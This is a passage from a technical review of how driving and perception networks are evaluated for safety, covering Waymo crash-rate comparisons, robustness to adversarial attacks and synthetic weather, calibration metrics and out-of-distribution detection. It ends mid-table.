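The planners in the table are end-to-end models, in which a network turns sensor data into a planned path. Vision-language driving models add a language model, which can also describe the scene or explain a manoeuvre. SimLingo, which uses only cameras and is trained to keep its language and driving consistent, completed 148 of the 220 routes without an infraction. SparseDriveV2, which has no language model, completed 154. The Driving Score of a single model can change by about five points between runs. The six-route difference is also well within chance variation, so adding language has not clearly helped or hurt on this benchmark.

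All of these models fail on more than a quarter of the routes, although the best do far better than UniAD. That is far too often for a driverless car, but the failure rate doesn't predict how the models would perform on real roads, because Bench2Drive puts 44 kinds of difficult situation into short routes, and an infraction can be running a red light rather than crashing. Converting the result into crashes per mile would require knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads.

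### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, so researchers can calculate a crash rate directly. The company's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covers 56.7 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, compares 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas.

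| Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo hits the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from only two crashes.

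Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence about its rate of fatal crashes. At the human rate, the expected number over that distance is 1.1, and the chance of having none is about one in three.

The intervals in the table reflect only chance. The result also depends on several disputed choices, including which crashes to count. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos. With all 372, the rate would be 7.4 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate, but the two rates would then count different kinds of crashes.

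Actual police involvement provides a rough check. Across all companies, federal records list police involvement in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of the 372 crashes involved the police. The rate would then be 59% below the human rate instead of 68%, which is still a large difference.

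The human benchmark is also open to dispute. Waymo's own published comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, adjusts the benchmark in two ways that Teoh and colleagues do not. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
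|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| All cities, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| San Francisco, Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

The two human rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five, partly because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. But the overall reductions agree almost exactly. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would still be about 74%. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, were also lower for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury.

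Empty cars make the injury figures look better. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect for driverless cars from all companies. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only crashes in which the driverless car was occupied raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

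These results do not extend to every road or every company. Both comparisons exclude freeway miles, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

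### What crash records add

Crash records document actual injuries in the mix of situations that the cars meet on the road, and they cover the whole system, including its maps and remote staff. They also show how crashes happen. Jang compared the types of crash in federal records, a method that needs no mileage data and so can include every company. The share of crashes in which a car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

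Such records can make driverless cars' crashes look more severe than they were, because companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. This difference disappeared when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

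Rates based on only a few crashes can also mislead. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above. Waymo's larger dataset, which counts only injury crashes, has 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark.

Waymo's data also include 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of its total. In most of the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was in front. NAVSIM's collision term would probably miss these crashes, because it counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault, and the recorded traffic in NAVSIM cannot respond to sudden braking.

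## How do networks perform on degraded, shifted and adversarial inputs?

Waymo's crash records come from four cities with almost no snow, so they provide little evidence of how its cars would perform in a blizzard. Researchers usually study such conditions by changing a network's inputs and measuring how much its score falls. They run three kinds of test, each representing a different hazard.

Synthetic corruption tests simulate bad weather and failing equipment by adding fog, blur or sensor noise to ordinary images or to scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The scene and labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption.

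Natural shift tests use real data from a place, season or device that the training data did not cover, because a network may face such conditions in use. Several things usually change at once, which makes a drop in the score harder to explain.

Adversarial tests simulate a deliberate attacker by searching for the small change to each input that most increases the network's error. Random noise almost never produces such a change, so a poor adversarial score does not mean the network will fail often in ordinary use.

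### Four ways to score a network

The simplest metric is the accuracy drop, which is the clean score minus the degraded score. Relative corruption error instead compares the network's errors with those of a fixed baseline network:

$$\text{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_l\,(1-A_{i,l})}{\sum_l\,(1-A^{\text{base}}_{i,l})}$$

Here $A_{i,l}$ is the accuracy on corruption type $i$ at severity level $l$. The average over all types is the mean corruption error, which *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses as its main robustness metric for eight kinds of lidar corruption.

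Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group of inputs the network handles worst. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still gets right after the most harmful alteration $\delta$ within a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\text{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\bigr]$$

A common limit is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

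The table applies these metrics to an invented sign classifier and 1,000 test images, 100 of them taken at night.

| Test | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 950 right | Clean accuracy 95% |
| The same images with added fog | 800 right | Accuracy drop 15 points |
| The same fog, compared with a baseline that gets 600 right | 200 errors against 400 | Relative corruption error 50% |
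| The night images alone | 77 of 100 right | Worst-group accuracy 77% |
| The ordinary images after an attack | 570 right | Robust accuracy at most 57% |

The two relative metrics can mislead someone checking a requirement, who needs the classifier's absolute accuracy in fog, which is 80%. A classifier that falls from 70% to 65% in fog has a smaller accuracy drop but makes far more errors there. The relative corruption error depends on the baseline. It is 50% here, even though the classifier gets a fifth of the foggy images wrong, and it would be 200% against a baseline that gets 90% of them right.

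### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The last row of the table includes "at most" because no attack can try every permitted alteration. A typical attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's error, makes that change, and repeats while keeping the total alteration within the limit. If PGD finds a harmful alteration, the network is not robust on that image, but PGD can miss alterations that a better attack would find.

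Suppose a classifier still labels 570 of 1,000 images correctly under one attack, and a second attack fools it on 70 of those 570. Its robust accuracy is then at most 50%, even if the second attack is weaker overall. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends running many attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof.

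Whether a network passes a robustness test can depend on the attack used. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with one method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks. With a pass mark of 50%, it would pass only under PGD. Another network, trained with a method that needs less computation, had a clean accuracy of 84.89% and a robust accuracy of zero.

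Many early defences disrupted the calculation that attacks such as PGD rely on, but inputs could still be altered to fool the network. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference had this flaw, and that attackers got around all seven. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated thirteen more. The developers of those defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which exploit knowledge of the defence, but not thoroughly enough.

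AutoAttack made it harder to overstate a model's robustness by testing it against weak attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the suite, which combines two improved versions of PGD with two other attacks and needs no tuning. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of more than 50 published models, often by more than 10%. RobustBench, the main adversarial leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, so developers of a defense no longer choose the attack that determines their score.

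Researchers disagree about how well a standard suite of attacks can measure robustness. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. RobustBench's maintainers think a standard suite is accurate for most networks, provided the leaderboard restricts the kinds it accepts. They also welcome adaptive attacks and want to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. That policy seems sensible for a ranking, but for a safety requirement, a pass under AutoAttack should count as a reason to begin adaptive testing.

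A network's measured robustness depends even on which software library runs the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. On the same dataset, an improved version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A developer who picked the second library could unintentionally overestimate a network's robustness.

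### Scores on the main adversarial leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The table gives the most robust network for each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
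| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All three use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after training and raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%. In July 2026, the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so progress there appears to have stalled.

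These scores are still far better than those of ordinary networks. Hesse and colleagues found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10%, so they used a weaker attack for their comparison.

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. The last column of the table exaggerates this difference, because the best ordinary networks are often larger or more modern than the robust ones. Bunzel also compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, and the average gap on ImageNet is 8.5 points.

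Whether robustness justifies the lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary ImageNet network correctly classifies 83.1% of unaltered images and none of those altered by an attacker. The robust network in the table would then make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 6.5% of the images. Few aircraft or cars would face attacks that often. But an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, so counting errors may understate the value of robustness.

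The limits of 4/255 and 8/255 also assume an unusual attacker, who can change every pixel but only slightly. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the protection from adversarial training does not carry over from one kind of attack to another. A robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 therefore doesn't verify that a network can withstand stickers.

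### Fog, snow and sensor faults in driving data

Researchers add corruptions to standard driving datasets and mark the corrupted versions with a "C". *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which together cover 27 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. The figures below are averages over the five levels, given as mean average precision for nuScenes-C and average precision on cars for KITTI-C, both out of 100.

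| Network and dataset | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, nuScenes-C | Camera | 41.65 | 5.73 | 24.97 | 32.76 | 41.68 |
| CenterPoint, nuScenes-C | Lidar | 59.28 | 55.90 | 56.08 | 43.78 | 54.20 |
| RoboDistill, nuScenes-C | Both | 70.52 | 69.00 | 68.77 | 68.00 | 68.55 |
| RoboDistill, KITTI-C | Both | 88.11 | 85.50 | 86.81 | 85.82 | 85.87 |

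The camera network fails almost completely in synthetic snow, and the lidar network performs worst in fog. Song and colleagues' proposed network, RoboDistill, loses less than three points in any weather.

RoboDistill's image component was trained on all the corruption types in the benchmark, so its high scores are weak evidence of how it would handle disturbances left out of training. With an ordinary version of the component, the score in KITTI-C rain fell from 86.81 to 56.76, while the score on nuScenes-C fell only from 68.77 to 66.21. Some of the difference may come from ordinary driving images, which were also in the training data. Training on simulated rain is still a reasonable way to prepare for real rain.

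Other faults lower RoboDistill's nuScenes-C score far more than weather does. The score falls to 47.34 when the lidar loses part of its field of view. An average over all 27 corruptions would largely hide this drop.

Many benchmarks corrupt only one sensor at a time. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that severe weather can degrade the camera and the lidar together, and adds tests in which snow or fog affects both at the same severity. A network that relies on its lidar when fog degrades the camera could do well on single-sensor tests but badly on a combined one.

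### New data and rare groups

Networks lose accuracy even on tests that were not designed to be harder. Most classifiers scored 6 to 10 points lower on a new CIFAR-10 test set collected by the original procedure, according to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026). The drop was slightly larger on a new ImageNet test set. Driving planners lost a similar amount when Poh and colleagues tested them in Pittsburgh, a city missing from the planners' training data.

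A change of weather can hurt a network's performance more than a change of city. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), lidar detectors trained only on clear-weather scans performed very poorly on real scans from snowy Canadian roads. Adding some real snow scans to the training data improved their performance greatly, and adding computer-generated snow improved it further.

Some natural-shift benchmarks test whether networks rely on shortcuts. In the standard Waterbirds benchmark, most training pictures of waterbirds have water behind them, so a network can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. Its accuracy is likely to be lowest on a group with misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. Spawrious is a similar benchmark with generated pictures of dogs. On its hardest version, only two of the methods compared in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) exceeded 80% average accuracy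 and 60% worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the relevant measure for a requirement that applies to every group.

*ConceptScope* (2025) sorted ImageNet pictures by how typical their contents and surroundings were and tested 34 networks on them. Networks that were more accurate on the most typical pictures also tended to be more accurate on the rarest. This supports using ordinary benchmarks to choose a network, but a gap in accuracy between typical and rare pictures remains.

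Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of cases inside the minority group and found that the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%. The method had protected the group only as it appeared in the original data.

### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

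If synthetic corruptions predict how networks perform in real bad weather, developers can test networks without waiting for fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene and were all trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street images. They compared the networks' scores on Cityscapes images altered by 15 synthetic corruptions, of a kind that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, with their scores on ACDC, a set of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

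| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) argues that synthetic corruptions are, on average, a reliable proxy for real ones, though not for every condition, so researchers do not need to photograph bad weather.

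I think the evidence suggests that the average correlation comes largely from some networks being better at everything, and only partly from the realism of the corruptions. Scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, based on the squared correlation. Scores in synthetic frost predict them much better, although frost looks less like real fog. The synthetic fog in this study is also a flat haze that doesn't thicken with distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Newer simulations account for distance and may predict scores in real fog better.

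A correlation between scores in synthetic and real snow shows how similarly the networks rank in both, not how close their scores are. Every network could score 20 points lower in real snow, and the correlation could still be perfect.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on real scans from snowy roads in Michigan and Canada. The detectors did better as the snowfall got heavier, whereas simulations usually predict a steady decline. Removing the falling snow from the Michigan scans raised scores by 6.72% on average, so the snowflakes did hurt detection. But cars in the heavy-snow scans also returned more laser points, which made them easier to detect. Yang and Bos suspect that snow on the cars enlarges their surface and reflects the laser more evenly, though they have not yet confirmed this.

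Comparing scores on these scans by snowfall would be misleading, because the cars also differ between scans and heavy snow would appear to improve lidar performance. Adding synthetic snow keeps the cars the same, so it can isolate the effect of falling snow. Real scans can include effects that most simulations omit, such as snow settling on the cars.

### From severity levels to metres

None of the scores above has a pass mark derived from a hazard, and most are only loosely tied to measurable conditions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are not calibrated in physical units such as snowfall or visibility, so someone writing an operational design domain cannot tell whether "fog, level 3" means visibility of 50 metres or 500.

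Averaging over the levels makes this worse. A network that scores 75 at all five levels has the same average as one that scores 90, 88, 85, 72 and 40. Averaging also gives every level equal weight, as if all were equally common, but nobody has measured how often each level occurs in operation.

Weather labels on real data are often just as vague. K-Radar, a set of 58 recorded drives, sorts its scenes by type of weather, which doesn't show how much the camera could see. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted them by visibility. Snow, rain or fog covered the whole image in 9 drives and part of it in 28.

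Fog is the easiest condition to calibrate. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate the same 666 driving scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog. The contrast of an object fades exponentially with distance, at a rate $\alpha$ that depends on the density of the fog. Visibility $V$ is the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air:

$$e^{-\alpha V}=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V=\frac{\ln 20}{\alpha}\approx\frac{3}{\alpha}$$

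The three densities have $\alpha$ values of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre, which correspond to visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, come closest to testing a requirement. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65 for detecting vehicles and determined in which weather three detectors reach it. They added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 KITTI images, in 4,201 combinations. The fog's $\alpha$ is 0.06 times its intensity, so by the formula above, visibility is 50 metres at an intensity of 1 and 100 metres at 0.5.

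| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | F1 at 100 m visibility and maximum darkness | Combinations passed, out of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 (fail) | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 (pass) | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 (pass) | 489 |

YOLO11s has the best clear-weather score and passes the most combinations, but it is the only detector that fails in this dark fog. Choosing a detector by its clear-weather score would therefore have been a mistake for those conditions. In slightly less darkness, YOLO11s crosses the pass mark at a fog intensity of about 0.465 (roughly 107 metres of visibility). An engineer could include this limit in an operational design domain, and a visibility sensor could check it on the road.

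To avoid testing every combination, Li and colleagues use a statistical model to choose the most informative ones. For three weather factors at nine levels each, about 69 of the 729 possible tests were usually enough to map which combinations the detector passes and which it fails. In 188 of 190 trials, the map misclassified at most 5% of the failing combinations and at most 5% of the passing ones. Using another detector's map raised the share of wrong decisions from under 1% to 34.5%, so a developer who changes the network has to make a new map.

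The pass mark is still not based on a hazard. Li and colleagues chose 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached in clear conditions. A detector with equal precision and recall could meet it while missing 35% of vehicles. The same method would work with a stricter mark derived from a safety objective, although these three detectors would probably fail it in clear weather.

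Extending the map to new roads and real weather is harder. For new images from a known drive, Li and colleagues predicted the right decision in 82% of weather conditions after four extra tests per image, but they still passed 16% of the conditions in which the detector failed. They have not tested the maps in natural weather on a new route, which would require real scenes with measured fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 7,527 lidar frames graded by how strongly the fog weakens the laser signal, but the fog is artificial and the detection results are still to come.

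## Do networks signal when they are likely to be wrong?

A visibility sensor can warn that fog is too thick for a detector, but no set of sensors covers every cause of error. A more general safeguard would be a warning from the network itself, usually a low confidence score for an output. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the goal as a model that can answer "I don't know", and notes that most models in practical use can't.

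### What a fallback changes

A system with a fallback can tolerate errors that come with a warning. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that people may not question a wrong output with 95% confidence, whereas high uncertainty lets someone intervene before a decision. If every flagged output triggers the fallback, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\Pr(\text{wrong, not flagged})+\Pr(\text{flagged})\times\Pr(\text{fallback fails}\mid\text{flagged})$$

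Suppose the taxiway component misses 1% of signs, which is 50 times Pai's limit, but flags 99% of the encounters in which it misses one. Unflagged misses then occur in one encounter in 10,000, which is half the limit. If the component flags 5% of all encounters, the fallback can fail in one flagged encounter in 500 without the total exceeding the limit.

A developer then has to verify the rate of unflagged errors, the rate of alarms, and the reliability of the fallback in flagged encounters. The fallback needs its own test on those encounters because they are harder than average. For example, pilots who take over the search for signs in low sun also have the sun in their eyes. A fallback doesn't remove the need for large samples. Showing that unflagged misses are rarer than one in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters with no unflagged misses.

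*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* measures some of these quantities for a runway detector that gets 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images wrong. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the design domain. A second checks simple image statistics such as brightness, and a third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows how many errors would be caught by rejecting the same number of images at random. All figures are percentages of all images.

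| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the errors, but they reject 41% of the images to do so, and the error rate among the accepted images is still 17.7%. Only the monitor of internal values does much better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the design domain even when the network is right about them.

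The image-statistics monitor did better on some artificially degraded images. It rejected every image with medium or strong noise, so it caught every error among them. But under medium frosted blur, the network got 38.6% of images wrong, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors.

### Calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ outputs into bins $B_1,\dots,B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

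$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j)-\text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

The table works through 1,000 invented outputs.

| Average confidence | Outputs | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 5 points | 0.010 |
| 80% | 300 | 249 (83%) | 3 points | 0.009 |
| 99% | 500 | 485 (97%) | 2 points | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.029, so confidence is off by about three percentage points on average. But the most confident bin, the one that matters to a system that acts only on high confidence, contains 15 errors, whereas 99% confidence implies five. The ECE also does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, and this network is underconfident in the first two bins and overconfident in the third.

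A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for finding errors. For example, a network that is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every output has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which outputs are wrong.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a network's confidence after training. The standard method, temperature scaling, dates from 2017. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a number $T$:

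$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two classes, a $T$ of 2 lowers a confidence of 99% to about 91%, and a $T$ of 0.5 raises 80% to about 94%. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested this method and three others on six image networks. The three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas earlier studies had mostly found networks overconfident. ConvNeXt, a newer network, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, so it works well on familiar data.

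They then added 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels. As severity increased, calibration got worse in the older networks but improved in the newer ones. The improvement is less encouraging than it appears, because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, and this happened to cancel some of the newer networks' initial underconfidence.

Post-hoc calibration helped less as the corruption became more severe, and it made some networks' calibration worse. For EVA, another newer network, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity level and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no adjustment. Post-hoc calibration helped ConvNeXt on a new set of ordinary photographs but hurt it on photographs selected because an earlier network had misclassified them. A likely reason is that correcting underconfidence on familiar images removes the margin that would have offset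 overconfidence on unfamiliar ones. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer improved more consistently.

The newer networks may not stay well calibrated under shift on other tasks. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on pictures of skin lesions and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose along with classification error. They attribute the networks' earlier robustness to extensive training on pictures similar to ImageNet's.

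One remedy is to let the temperature depend on how unusual the input looks. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a small physical car driving around an indoor track. A network estimates from a camera image whether the car will still be close enough to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later. A second network, trained on ordinary driving, compresses and reconstructs each image. The calibrator raises the temperature when the reconstruction differs a lot from the original, and when the car's steering and predicted motion look unusual.

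They tested the calibrator in darkness, with blur, with disturbed steering and throttle commands, and with processing delays, none of which were in its training data. The average ECE was 0.274 without calibration, 0.218 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.116 with the new method. This is a substantial improvement, but confidence that is off by nearly 12 points on average is still too inaccurate for a rule such as "act only above 99%". The ECE in ordinary driving was 0.121, so the remaining error isn't due only to the shift in conditions.

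The redrawn images also revealed most of the steering faults and delays, even though these don't alter the camera. These faults push the car off its usual path, which makes the camera's view unusual. The warning may therefore come only after the car has begun to drift.

Calibrated uncertainty can also help detect faulty measurements. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates the positions of points on a runway and the uncertainty of each estimate. A fault check adapted from satellite navigation then rejects faulty outputs before the aircraft uses them.

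### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system accepts an output if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the calibration example, accepting only the 500 most confident outputs gives a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 3%. Also accepting the middle bin raises coverage to 80% and risk to 8.3%, and accepting everything gives a risk of 13.6%.

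A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk for every possible coverage. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, or AURC, where lower is better:

$$\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 \text{risk}(u)\,du$$

The area is useful for ranking networks, but a safety requirement concerns the one threshold the system will use. Selective risk multiplied by coverage is the share of all inputs with an unflagged error, the first term in the failure formula above. In this example, that share is 1.5% at 50% coverage.

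The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it measures something that ECE doesn't. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the curve because it doesn't change that order. A developer whose network assigns high confidence to its errors therefore needs a better network or a different score.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags those below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence in its most probable class. Another common score uses the network's internal values $e(x)$ just before the final layer. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far these are from the average $\mu_c$ of each training class, allowing for how the values normally vary together ($\Sigma$), and the score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class:

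$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

Benchmarks mostly evaluate such scores with two measures. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray study, applied to telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so guessing again gives 0.5. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95% of familiar ones.

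Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's confidence and internal values are the wrong basis for detecting inputs unlike its training data. Training teaches a classifier to tell its own classes apart but doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has the feature it uses to tell cats from dogs.

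Their experiments support this. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network's internal values for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. In networks trained on ImageNet, selecting the internal features that best separated familiar inputs from one unfamiliar set raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but made detection of other unfamiliar sets worse. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be can't select features this way.

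Confidence scores also do not distinguish doubt about which class an input belongs to from doubt about whether the input is familiar. A network may be unsure which of two familiar classes a blurred sign belongs to, even though blurred signs were common in training. Li, Lu and colleagues say that ensembles, larger models and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs do not remove the underlying problem. They acknowledge that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue against relying on such results in general.

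In Mao and colleagues' tests with a small car, the safety network's own confidence distinguished ordinary images from shifted ones with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. A separate signal, the error in the redrawn images, reached 0.83.

### Why most alarms are false

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and wrongly accepts 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it would correctly flag about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

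| | Inputs | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 80 | 20 |
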